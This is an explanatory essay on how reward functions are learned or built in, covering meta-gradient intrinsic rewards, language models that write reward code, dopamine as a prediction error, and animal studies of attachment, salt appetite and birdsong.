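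The agent happens to pick up the key. Its update adds 0.5η to θ, which is zero because η is still 0. Each extra unit of η would have added 0.5 to θ, and the chance of picking up the key rises by 0.25 per unit of θ. The meta-gradient is therefore 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so η rises to 0.125. The next time the agent picks up the key, the learned reward makes it more likely to do so again.

This network learns to output whatever rewards improve the policy, whereas a critic learns to predict the return accurately. The network's rewards don't have to add up to the true return, as RUDDER's must, or cancel out, as potential-based shaping rewards must, so they can change which behaviour is best for the agent.

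Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games. Agents with the learned reward beat a standard actor-critic agent on all 15, and on nine of them the improvement was more than 10% on a scale normalised by human scores. The comparison somewhat favours the learned reward, because the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of settings for it and reported the best, but left the standard agent at its defaults. The learned reward also did better than a constant bonus for staying alive on all but two games.

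In tests on five simulated robots, agents received the true reward only as a lump sum every 20 steps. Without tuning for individual robots, the learned reward improved PPO on four of them and made it worse on the fifth. Agents trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as agents trained on both rewards on three robots, better on one and worse on one. The learned reward therefore contained most of the information about the task that those agents needed.

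The equations imply that a reward learned within one life could outlast the reward it came from, though these experiments didn't test this. If the true reward stops for good, G_ex is 0 and so is the meta-gradient, which leaves the learned reward unchanged. A value estimate would instead fall towards zero, as the estimates in the corridor did when the goal stopped giving a reward. In the practical version, which uses a critic to estimate G_ex, the learned reward would keep changing until the critic's estimates had also fallen to zero. After that, the learned reward would stay fixed and the agent would keep pursuing it, with no gradient left to correct it.

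### Rewards learned over many lives

When an agent learns its reward and its policy together, it is hard to tell what the reward contains. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) separated the two by passing only the reward from one life to the next. Each new agent started with a random policy, faced a task drawn from a family of similar tasks, and trained on the learned reward alone. The researchers scored the reward by lifetime return, the true reward an agent collected over all the episodes of its life. Their method addresses the optimal reward problem with a gradient instead of a search through candidate rewards.

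The reward network also had a memory and received the agent's whole history, including the true rewards, while the agent's policy received only the current state. A life could include thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through, so the method differentiated through five at a time and used a learned value estimate for the true reward in the rest of the life. Training ran 64 lives in parallel and updated the reward network 200,000 times.

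In the simplest task, the agent could walk to one of three objects, A, B or C, in a small room. At the start of each life, the program drew a value for A between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5. These values stayed fixed for 50 episodes. An agent that always chose C would average 0.25 per episode, while one that always chose the better of A and C would average about 0.40. The learned reward led new agents to try A in one early episode and C in another, then to return to whichever was better, and it discouraged B throughout. Agents trained on it did nearly as well as a strategy the researchers designed by hand.

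Trying A in the first episode earns nothing on average, so a reward function scored one episode at a time would learn to discourage it. When the researchers used single-episode return instead of lifetime return, the learned reward did worse on this task and two others. Removing the network's memory also hurt performance.

The other tasks led to different kinds of reward:

| Task | What the learned reward encouraged |
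|---|---|
| Find a hidden goal that stays in one place for life | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then going straight back to it |
| Choose among objects when A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Choosing the better object, but less firmly just before each swap |
| Open one of three boxes, all of which need a key | Picking up the key first, then exploring the boxes as in the object task |

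With the hidden goal, the network had in effect learned a curiosity that stops once the agent finds the goal, whereas a standard novelty bonus kept drawing agents away afterward. In the swapping task, the learned reward became negative a few episodes before the change, which made the agent's choices more random and helped it adapt. The key earned no true reward, and agents trained on the true reward alone never learned to open a box. The researchers had built worlds in which boxes need keys, but they hadn't programmed the reward network to reward picking up keys.

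Zheng and colleagues next compared their learned reward with two methods that pass on a policy, to find out what a learned reward carries that a learned policy doesn't. MAML finds starting weights that can adapt to a new task in a few updates. RL² uses many lives to train a policy with a memory, so that it can adapt without changing its weights. On the original tasks, agents from both methods did better at first because they already knew how to move around. Agents trained on the learned reward eventually reached a level similar to RL²'s and did better than MAML, though RL² did better overall.

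The researchers then reversed the agent's controls in the three-object room, so that the action for left moved it right and the action for up moved it down. New agents still learned well from the learned reward, while both transferred policies did poorly. The learned reward also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves, and for agents that used Q-learning, although it had only trained actor-critic agents before. MAML and RL² have no obvious way to handle either change.

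Reversing the controls is a fairly easy test for the learned reward. A new agent starts with a random policy, so the reversal affects it only if the reward depends on the names of the actions. The tests with diagonal moves and a new learning algorithm are better evidence that the reward transfers, but all of these tests took place in a room of 25 squares, and none changed what the objects did.

Within those limits, the results clearly show that the learned reward carried information about where to go, and each agent learned for itself how to get there. This is slower when nothing has changed, but it lets agents adapt when the old way of getting there stops working.

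### A learning rule found by machine

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) also used meta-gradients to discover the rule by which an agent learns, including what the agent should predict and how it should use the predictions. The resulting rule included its own form of bootstrapping. Although it was discovered entirely in toy environments, it could train agents to play Atari games at a non-trivial level.

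In *DiscoRL*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) extended this to a large population of agents, each in its own environment. Every agent receives the ordinary reward from its environment. A shared meta-network takes in each agent's rewards and predictions and determines how the agent's policy and predictions should change. The meta-network starts out random, so its learning rule is useless at first. The researchers measure how well the agents perform and use the meta-gradient to improve the meta-network.

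Some of the agents' predictions have a fixed meaning, such as the value of an action. Others are numbers with no preset meaning, and their use is left to the meta-network. Oh and colleagues examined these free predictions after training and found that they carried information about events a moderate time ahead. Some anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated the future entropy of the policy, which is high when the policy gives several actions similar probabilities.

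The researchers discovered one version of the rule on 57 Atari games and tested it on two sets of unfamiliar environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those environments to the training set, discovered a second version, and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report in *Nature* that the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several of these benchmarks, and that adding more varied environments made the rule stronger.

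The free predictions are closer to value estimates than to rewards, since the agent uses them to learn but isn't trained to accumulate them. They show that an agent can learn to track an abstract quantity, such as its own future indecision, without anyone specifying it. The role of each prediction is harder to determine, because a prediction can correlate with future entropy but be useful for some other reason.

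### Language models that write rewards

Learning a reward by meta-gradient requires continuous reward weights and a chain of updates short enough to differentiate through. An engineer can avoid both requirements by writing a reward function, training an agent on it and revising the code. In 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, a system in which a language model does the engineer's job. The model writes a batch of reward functions from a description of the task and the simulator, and an agent trains on each one. The model then receives the best function and its results before writing the next batch. According to Metoyer, Ma and colleagues reported that these rewards beat expert-written ones on most of their tasks.

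Eureka's language model doesn't learn from these trials, except through what appears in its next prompt. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, instead train the model that writes the rewards. Their method, DERL, uses a small language model as the proposer. It writes eight reward formulas at a time, and a separate model trains on each. The success rate of each trained model on a set of validation tasks then serves as the proposer's own reward:

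∇ψ J = E[v(φ) ∇ψ log πψ(φ)]

Here φ is a formula, v(φ) is the validation score of the model trained on it, and ψ denotes the proposer's weights. This is an ordinary policy gradient in which writing a formula is the action and a full training run produces the reward. The signal is noisier than differentiating through the training run, but the method works for discrete formulas and for runs that take hours.

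The formulas can only combine four scores that the researchers define. For tasks with many steps, g₁ is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 otherwise. The other three measure how well its actions in the first, middle and last third of the attempt match the purposes it gave for them, such as planning or exploring. One formula the proposer wrote was

g₁ + g₂g₃/2 − g₄/3

It penalises good steps near the end, which looks odd, but success still matters most because a successful attempt always scores at least 0.67 and a failed one at most 0.5.

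The main tests used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and ScienceWorld, which has primary-school science experiments. The table gives success rates in per cent. The columns for new tasks show results on task types that appeared in neither the search nor the training.

| Reward | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new tasks | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
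| Average of the four scores | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 |
| RLVMR, designed by hand | 89.1 | 56.3 | 46.9 | 26.5 |
| DERL, one formula | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| DERL, a new formula each round | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 |

With one formula, DERL clearly beats the hand-designed reward on new tasks, but its lead on familiar tasks is within the margin of error. In the last row, changing the formula between rounds doubled the success rate on familiar ScienceWorld tasks but barely changed it on new ones, so most of the gain seems to have been specific to the training tasks.

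Mathematics left less room for improvement, because correctness is already a good reward signal. When the model trained on the MATH benchmark alone, averaging in extra scores for things like formatting lowered its accuracy on that benchmark from 59.1% to 54.9%, while DERL's formulas raised it to 60.5% or 60.9%.

On ALFWorld, DERL took up to 128 training runs to find one formula, while each baseline needed only one. Cheng and colleagues therefore also compared DERL with other searches of the same size on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The final model reached 79.2% with DERL, 77.2% when GPT-4o wrote the formulas in the style of Eureka, and 76.5% when the proposer generated formulas without being trained. Rewarding only correct answers gave 75.8%. This is good evidence that training the proposer helps, but not that DERL is better than Eureka, because GPT-4o had to use the same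 four scores and couldn't add terms of its own.

In one ALFWorld run, the proposer mainly learned to avoid bad formulas. Between the first and fourth rounds, the average validation score of its eight formulas rose from 0.44 to 0.87, but the best score rose only from 0.895 to 0.898. Some early formulas had unbalanced brackets, and others penalised success. Once those had disappeared, the differences between formulas were hardly larger than chance variation. The proposer wrote the same formula three times in the fourth round, and its scores ranged from 0.875 to 0.893.

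### More freedom for the writer

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R²E*, returned to free-form code and an untrained proposer, but changed how the language model searches. In Eureka, the search can lose a good reward function from an earlier round after a bad batch. R²E keeps the five best reward functions found so far and gives the model separate instructions for proposing unusual new ideas, cautiously repairing the current best function, and combining two good functions. The share of new ideas falls from 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round to none in the fifth.

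The researchers tested R²E on 14 simulated robot tasks, six from Isaac Gym and eight two-handed tasks from Bi-DexHands. All the automated methods used Qwen3-Max as their language model, including RF-Agent, which organises its search for rewards as a tree. In the table, 0 is the score of an agent rewarded only for completing the task, and 1 is the score of an agent trained on the reward that the benchmark's designers wrote.

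| Isaac Gym task | Eureka | RF-Agent | R²E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Anymal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Quadcopter | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| AllegroHand | 1.70 | 1.80 | 2.07 |
| FrankaCabinet | 3.10 | 6.63 | 8.13 |
| ShadowHand | 0.71 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| Average | 1.46 | 2.15 | 2.49 |

R²E was best on every task, but the cabinet task accounts for most of its lead in the average. The designers' reward worked so poorly there that every other method scored high by comparison. Without that task, the averages are 1.13 for Eureka, 1.26 for RF-Agent and 1.36 for R²E. R²E also had the highest average success rate on each of the eight two-handed tasks. Longer searches also helped. On a task with a pen, the success rate rose from 39% after one round to 90% after five and 92% after seven.

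On another two-handed task, LiftUnderarm, the first batch of reward functions all scored zero. A policy-gradient update like DERL's would have had no learning signal, because every formula had the same score. The language model could still read the failed code and write different functions, and it soon produced one that worked. It could do this because it had information from outside the search, including whatever it had learned from human writing about robots and code.

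### What people still supplied

| System | Score that judges the reward or rule | Building blocks | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, one life | Game score or robot reward | States and actions | One game or robot at a time |
| Zheng and colleagues, many lives | True reward over a lifetime | The agent's history | Families of small grid worlds |
| Oh and colleagues | Performance on the environments' own rewards | A policy, some fixed predictions and some free ones | Atari games, later also ProcGen and DMLab-30 |
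| Cheng and colleagues | Success on validation tasks | Four hand-written scores and arithmetic | Text tasks and mathematics problems |
| Chang and colleagues | A measure of success for each task | The simulator's variables and a language model's knowledge | One robot task at a time |

In every case, people chose the outer score that the system needed to evaluate rewards. The systems differ much more in what they built rewards from. DERL could adjust the value of a well-chosen early step, but the researchers had already decided that such steps should have a score. R²E could generate new terms, but it used a language model that had probably been trained on a good deal of human reward code. The networks that Zheng and colleagues trained had the least to start from, and they needed very large numbers of simulated lifetimes in very small environments.

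The reward for picking up the key is the clearest case here of a reward for an intermediate goal that nobody specified. The reward network's weights stop changing once the search ends, so this reward is fixed for each new agent, as hunger is for an animal. If the boxes began to open without a key, the network would probably still reward agents for fetching the key, because it was never trained on a lifetime in which the key was useless.

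## Evidence from animals and brains

Researchers can read a simulated agent's reward function in its code, but they have to infer an animal's from its behaviour and brain recordings. The most informative experiments break the usual link between a built-in reward and the things that predict it, as the changed rules did in chess.

### Juice and the light that predicts it

Temporal-difference learning came partly from animal psychology. Barto recalls in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, that he and Sutton based it on the idea that predictors of reward act as rewards themselves. At the time, nobody had data connecting the algorithm with dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells release to influence others.

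Wolfram Schultz recorded single dopamine cells in the midbrains of monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed these recordings and showed that a TD model reproduces them. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice if it touched a lever after a light came on. At first, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice came, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

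A TD error behaves in the same way. Let the juice be worth 1, with γ = 1, and suppose the monkey cannot predict when the light will come on:

| Event | Reward + new estimate − old estimate | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Juice, before learning | 1 + 0 − 0 | 1 |
| Light, after learning | 0 + 1 − 0 | 1 |
| Juice, after learning | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 |
| No juice when it is due | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 |

The last row is the most informative. The cells went quiet when the juice was due, more than a second after the light, though nothing happened in the room to signal that moment. The monkey's brain must therefore have stored when the juice should come as well as whether it would.

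On this account, dopamine is the error signal, although people often call it the brain's reward signal. The juice still counts as a reward when it no longer causes a burst of dopamine. The recordings therefore show the effect of a learned value estimate, while the built-in part is whatever made the juice worth 1 on the first day.

A match between a model and a recording doesn't show that the recorded signal causes learning. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested in rats whether dopamine signals do, using an effect called blocking. A rat that already knows that one cue predicts food learns almost nothing about a second cue that later accompanies it, because the food is no longer a surprise and δ is zero. When the researchers used light to activate the rats' dopamine cells just as the expected food arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue, which is what should happen if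 the burst acts as a positive δ.

### A rival account of dopamine

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that dopamine only resembles a TD error in the experiments people usually run. In their model, an animal that receives a reward looks back at what came before it. Suppose a tone preceded nine of the last ten rewards, but the chance that a tone has just sounded at any random moment is only one in ten. The tone precedes reward far more often than chance predicts, so it is probably a cause. Dopamine, in this model, signals that an event's causes are worth learning. Jeong and colleagues call the signal ANCCR, for adjusted net contingency for causal relations.

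They ran 11 tests in mice, measuring dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, the region where the evidence for TD errors had been strongest. These are six of the comparisons:

| Test | Standard TD prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mice new to sugar water receive drops at random times | Response starts high and falls slightly | It rose in every mouse |
| The previous drop was longer ago than usual | Smaller response | Larger response |
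| The delay from cue to reward grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Weaker response to the cue | No significant change |
| The reward stops coming | Response to the cue fades as the mice stop licking in anticipation | It stayed positive well after they stopped |
| A second cue arrives during the wait for the first reward | A dip | A rise, smaller than usual |
| Two cues precede the reward, and a laser inhibits dopamine cells from the second cue onwards | No learning | Every mouse learned |

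The first result is especially hard for the TD account to explain. A prediction error is largest when nothing predicted the reward, yet the response kept growing with experience. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they weren't just slow to learn that sugar is good.

Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that TD learning can be defended, because its predictions depend on what counts as a state. If the model covers only the seconds between cue and reward, free rewards delivered at other times shouldn't affect the response to the cue. If the model also gives a value to the wait before the cue, free rewards raise that value, so the cue is less of an improvement and δ is smaller. Jeong and colleagues say they can't rule out every choice of states, and object that this freedom makes the theory impossible to falsify. That is a reasonable objection to TD learning as a general account of the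 brain, though any particular choice of states can be tested.

They also checked whether the response moved backward from the reward to the cue, as in the corridor, which is specific to TD learning. They found that the response to the cue grew without this backward shift. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues had reported a gradual backward shift in the same year, and the two groups have not settled why their results differ.

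Lechen Qian and colleagues responded in 2025 with an experiment designed to separate the two theories. They trained mice on a cue that predicted reward, then added extra rewards, which came without warning for some mice and after a second cue for others. In both cases the original cue preceded a smaller share of the rewards, so a purely retrospective learner should lose interest in it equally. In the TD account, unannounced rewards raise the value of waiting, while a second cue takes over part of the prediction of those rewards. The original cue lost more of its effect when the extra rewards were unannounced, as the TD account predicts.

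*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* disputes that reading. Mice may come to treat two cues that lead to the same reward as partly the same cue. If so, every announced reward would still follow "a cue", which would protect the original association, while an unannounced reward would weaken it. This explanation is possible, but it gives the retrospective model some of the flexibility that its supporters object to in TD learning.

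More recent experiments have examined the timing of rewards. In the corridor, each walk moves an estimate by the same fraction α however long the agent rests between walks. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, in direct proportion to the gap. Over a fixed training time, mice given up to 20 times as many rewards learned no more. One could add a step size that grows with the gap to a TD model, but the standard theory doesn't call for one. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) reach the related conclusion that behaviour depends on how much information a cue gives about when reward will come.

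In some experiments dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward, and theorists have argued over whether the climb is a value estimate or a series of prediction errors. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found that in their mice the climb appeared only when the gaps between trials were short compared with the trials themselves.

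Researchers also disagree about what a dopamine error teaches. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, gave rats a reward first and a cue afterwards. The rats still learned which reward went with the cue, and inhibiting dopamine cells at the transition from reward to cue abolished that learning. A single number for value couldn't represent this information. Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine carries a general teaching signal that helps the brain learn what leads to what.

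As of 2026, the claim that dopamine release is the textbook TD error δ looks too strong, at least in the accumbens core. It is not yet clear whether a TD model with better states, a retrospective model, or some mixture will replace it. The dispute has limited bearing on the origin of rewards, because both theories need a starting point. Jeong and colleagues assume that some stimuli are innately meaningful and that others become meaningful by causing those stimuli. This restates the old distinction between primary rewards and secondary reinforcers.

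### Cloth and wire mothers

In the 1950s, many psychologists applied that distinction to love. They held that an infant becomes attached to its mother because she feeds it, so milk is the primary reward and the mother is a secondary reinforcer. Harry Harlow tested this with rhesus monkeys and reported the results in *The Nature of Love* (1958).

Harry Harlow separated infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers within hours of birth and gave each one two artificial mothers, one made of bare wire and one covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth. The wire mother fed four of the infants and the cloth mother fed the other four. Both groups spent most of their clinging time on the cloth mother, and the infants fed by the wire mother went to it for little besides milk. If feeding created the attachment, those infants should have preferred the wire mother. When a toy bear beating a drum frightened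 the infants, they went to the cloth mother, regardless of which mother fed them.

As the wire-fed infants got older, they spent less time with the mother that fed them and more with the cloth one. This trend is even harder to reconcile with the feeding theory, because a value estimate learned from milk should have grown with every meal.

Harlow's experiment shows that soft contact is rewarding without help from food. Milk also contributes, at least for young infants, who preferred the mother that gave milk when Harlow and Stephen Suomi later compared two cloth mothers, only one of which did. The original experiment doesn't show that attachment itself is a primary reward. Infant monkeys aren't born wanting a particular cloth mother, but they could learn to value one because it provides contact. The mother would then be a secondary reinforcer, valued for its softness rather than for milk.

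Harlow argued against this kind of explanation by pointing out that a drive learned from food fades quickly once the food stops, whereas affection for a mother can last a lifetime. But a real mother keeps providing contact, protection and company long after she stops providing milk. To show that attachment had become independent of everything it once predicted, an experimenter would have to remove all of these. The same difficulty arises with the founder who still cares about a company that can never be sold.

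### Wanting salt before tasting it

Harlow's infant monkeys had weeks to learn, so a cleaner test is to change what an animal needs and observe its next response, before any learning can occur.

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound. A tube then squirted salt solution, about three times as concentrated as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar solution, and a third by nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

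After at least 50 such pairings, injections made the rats sodium deficient for the first time. The next day the salt lever slid out again, but without any salt. The rats approached it on its first appearance, sniffed it, gripped it and nibbled it. Across the test they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever.

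A stored value estimate can't produce this behaviour. Every earlier squirt of salt had lowered the lever's estimated value, and the rats had tasted nothing since that could raise it. A TD learner would have had to taste the salt while in its new bodily state, find it rewarding, and then use that reward to raise its estimate for the lever.

Giving the stored estimate an input for the state of the body, so that the lever has one value for a normal rat and another for a deficient one, would not explain the rats' behavior. The rats had never been deficient before, so experience would have left the second value at its starting point. That could explain indifference to the salt lever, but the rats gnawed at it and left alone the useless third lever, which would have had the same untrained value.

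The rats must have combined two pieces of information on the spot. They had learned that this lever means a salty taste, but not that a salty taste is good for an animal short of sodium, so that second part was presumably built in. A drive-reduction reward, such as the one Keramati and Gutkin formalised, depends on the state of the body in the right way, but the rat still needs to remember what the lever predicts to use it. Five days later, when the rats had restored their sodium levels, the lever lost much of its attraction, again without another taste of the strong solution.

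Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009). In outline, the model adds log κ to the learned value of a cue, where κ stands for the current state of the body and brain. If the salt lever has a learned value of −1, then κ = 1 leaves it at −1 and κ = 10 raises it to about +1.3. The model describes the reversal well but explains less, because κ has to rise for salt and not for sugar, and the sum doesn't show how the brain identifies which cue the new need concerns.

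Not every part of the brain seems to have access to the built-in reward. In earlier experiments, rats trained to work for salt often didn't work harder when they became salt-deficient until they had tasted salt again. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue in front of the animal makes the difference. Their own experiment used a small group, and previous training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat any lever as attractive, although it didn't have that effect on the third lever.

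Dopamine's role is also uncertain. In a separate group of rats, the salt cue and salt deficiency together strongly activated the nucleus accumbens and the area that contains many of the brain's dopamine cells. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, found that rats' dopamine responses to a food fell after they had eaten their fill of it and recovered when they were hungry again. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens did not affect salt appetite. Dopamine there may reflect the new value of salt without being necessary for wanting it.

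### A song as the standard

Salt is the same in every generation, but the song a young male zebra finch has to learn varies from one family to the next. He memorises the song of an adult tutor, usually his father, and then practises for weeks until his own song resembles it, though nobody feeds him for a good copy. According to *Correctness is its own reward*, a learner of this kind has to construct an internal reward function from its representation of a good performance.

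Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, tested whether dopamine cells signal errors in a bird's own song. They chose one syllable of each adult bird's song and played a 50-millisecond sound over a little under half of its repetitions, so that the bird seemed to hear himself make a mistake. They recorded 125 cells in 26 birds. Most didn't respond, but 17 did, all in the same way. Their firing fell by an average of 75% when the bird heard the distorted syllable, and rose by 77% when the syllable could have been distorted but wasn't.

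Most dopamine cells in the area have other functions. But of the 14 that the researchers could trace to Area X, a brain region that finches need to learn song, 13 signalled errors.

The rise in firing after an undistorted syllable makes sense if the bird compares each syllable with how well that syllable has been going lately. Ten birds heard one syllable distorted 49% of the time and another 20% of the time. If a clean syllable scores 1 and a distorted one 0, the expected scores are 0.51 and 0.80, so a clean version should produce an error of +0.49 for the first syllable and +0.20 for the second. The cells' firing rose by 67% and 22%, respectively. The drops after distorted versions fit less well, since the second syllable should have produced a larger drop but the two were nearly equal. The kind of dopamine cell Schultz studied also tracks negative errors less well, perhaps because a cell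 that normally fires slowly has little room to fire less.

The added sound counted as bad only when the bird was trying to sing something else. When the researchers played recordings of his song to him while he was silent, distorted and clean versions had the same effect on these cells, which is evidence that the added sound was not simply unpleasant. In the Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017), the researchers concluded that birds compare their singing both with the memorised template, their ultimate goal, and with a prediction based on recent practice. In reinforcement learning terms, a match to the template is the reward and the prediction is the value estimate.

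Later work shows that the signal changes what birds sing. Kasdin, Duffy and Gadagkar (2025) recount that stimulating the dopamine connections to Area X whenever a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch led him to sing it higher, and that disrupting dopamine there impaired such adjustments. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* reports a similar impairment in Bengalese finches, a related species, when researchers depleted the birds' dopamine and then altered how the birds heard their own voices.

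All of those birds were adults whose songs the experimenters had interfered with. Kasdin and colleagues followed young finches learning naturally and measured dopamine in Area X as they practised. Dopamine rose after versions of a syllable that were closer to the bird's eventual adult song than his recent attempts, and fell after versions that were further away. It also helped predict how the song would change next. The researchers used the bird's own later song as the standard because they couldn't observe the template in his memory. A signal that drives learning would be higher for versions closer to the song the bird ends up with, so this is strong evidence that dopamine guides the song and somewhat weaker evidence about what the bird compares it with.

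Young songbirds clearly learn much of the standard for their song, and the drive to match it appears to be innate. Young males practise alone before they have a mate, so past rewards are unlikely to explain the effort. In a 2016 study, Makoto Araki and colleagues had Bengalese finches raise zebra finches. The young birds copied their foster fathers' syllables but spaced them with the silent gaps of a zebra finch, so part of the standard is inherited. Samantha Carouso-Peck and Michael Goldstein found in 2019 that young males copied more accurately when a video of an approving female rewarded their better attempts, so other rewards can also help.

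The finch comes closer than the rat to having a reward that nobody specified. His genes contain no description of his father's song, yet his dopamine cells signal success when he produces it. Evolution seems to have fixed a rule that he should match whatever he memorised at a certain age. The reward networks of Zheng and colleagues had much the same form, since they took an agent's history as an input. Once the finch has memorised the song, the reward no longer depends on his father, who may be long gone. But he can't choose any target he likes, or replace song matching with a different kind of goal.

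### Goals that last for one trial

People can assign value to a new outcome in seconds. Samuel McDougle and colleagues studied how they do this in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (2022). Volunteers in a brain scanner learned by trial and error which of several pictures to choose. In one condition, a good choice earned points. In the other, each trial began with two new abstract images, and the instructions designated one as the goal. A good choice usually made the goal image appear.

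An image that a volunteer has never seen can't be a secondary reinforcer in its own right, because it has never been followed by a reward. The volunteers still learned from the images, and brain areas that receive dopamine responded to them much as they did to points. These responses were related to activity in the prefrontal cortex, which people use to hold instructions in mind. McDougle and colleagues suggest that signals from the prefrontal cortex determine what the older reward circuits treat as success.

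This experiment is some of the best evidence that an abstract, arbitrary goal can engage the reward system, but it leaves the source of the goal's value uncertain. Volunteers have spent their lives being praised, paid and promoted for doing what they were asked, so "I did the task correctly" may be a powerful secondary reinforcer that can give value to any new image. Alternatively, people may find reaching a goal rewarding from birth, as finches apparently do with matching a song. The experiment is consistent with both explanations. The scanner also measures blood flow, which is only indirectly connected with dopamine. Each goal lasted for a single trial, so the study doesn't show that a goal adopted this way can keep its value for years after the person's reasons for adopting it are gone.

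### The man who could not decide

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after a stroke or an accident. The man spoke well and did fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever took the case as a hint that emotions shape the human value function and that people may need them to make decisions.

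He did not name the patient, but the closest match is EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. Damasio's book *Descartes' Error* (1994) seems to describe the same man under the name Elliot. At 35, EVR had surgery to remove a brain tumour and lost much of the lower middle part of his frontal lobes. His intelligence stayed well above average, but he then put his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing the menus, seating and management.

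Damasio's explanation was close to Sutskever's. Damasio argued that when a person considers an option, the brain revives a bodily feeling from similar past occasions, and this feeling marks the option as good or bad. On this view, EVR could list the consequences of every option, but no option felt better than the others.

The clinical reports don't show that a man lost his emotions and nothing else. Damasio and his colleagues found in 1990 that patients with this kind of damage had almost none of the slight sweating that accompanies emotion when they merely looked at disturbing pictures. But they responded normally to a loud noise, and their responses to the pictures improved when they had to describe what they saw, so they evidently kept some capacity for emotional response.

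The damaged region also has other functions in decision-making. Patients like EVR do badly in a card game in which two decks pay well at first and later bring heavy losses. They keep choosing those decks, which Damasio's group took as a failure of the warning feeling. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer began with a run of wins. Similar patients then played about as well as healthy people. In the original game, they may have had trouble revising an outdated estimate, which is a fault in learning from rewards and needn't involve missing emotions.

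We also can't infer from the case what evolution hard-coded, because EVR had 35 years of experience before his operation. If emotions act as value estimates, he could have lost estimates he was born with, estimates he had learned, or the ability to consult either.

Sutskever's argument for a built-in component rests more on the simplicity of emotions. He said complex machinery can be very useful in the setting it suits, but simple machinery stays useful across a wide range of settings. Emotions that evolved in early mammals, he argued, still serve people fairly well in a very different world. This is plausible, but the word "emotion" probably covers both built-in rewards and learned estimates. Some fears behave more like built-in rewards, and a person may remain terrified of harmless spiders after years of living with them. A new driver's nervousness, however, fades with practice, as a learned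 estimate would.

Patients who suffer the damage in infancy offer a partial check, because they had little time to learn beforehand. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two patients injured before 16 months of age. As adults, they had normal intelligence but made disastrous decisions, as EVR did. Unlike people injured in adulthood, they also showed a poor grasp of social and moral rules when asked about them. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the region helps children acquire values.

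## How a genome could build in a desire it cannot describe

A young zebra finch can check his song against the memory of a sound, but people also care about things that no sense organ detects, such as whether their neighbours respect them. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever raised the problem of how a genome could build in such a desire. Evolution could make an animal want food that smells good because the nose has receptors for the chemicals, and genes can direct the growth of a connection from those receptors to the dopamine cells. But a person has to work out whether their neighbours respect them from remarks, glances and invitations, using concepts that the brain learned after birth.

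Sutskever still believes strongly that the desire is built in. It appears very reliably, even in people with serious mental and emotional problems. He thinks it evolved fairly recently, so it seems to have been easy to evolve. He knew of no satisfying explanation.

In the reward searches described earlier, researchers supplied the concepts that a reward could use, such as an open box, but nobody gives a human embryo the concept of respect.

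### An address in the cortex

Sutskever suggested that evolution might have hard-coded a location in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, so that activity at certain "GPS coordinates" counts as rewarding whatever the neurons there have come to represent. He thought this guess was probably wrong. It relies on most cortical regions lying in roughly the same place in everyone. These regions form because neurons in the cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, so neurons that work on the same task group together.

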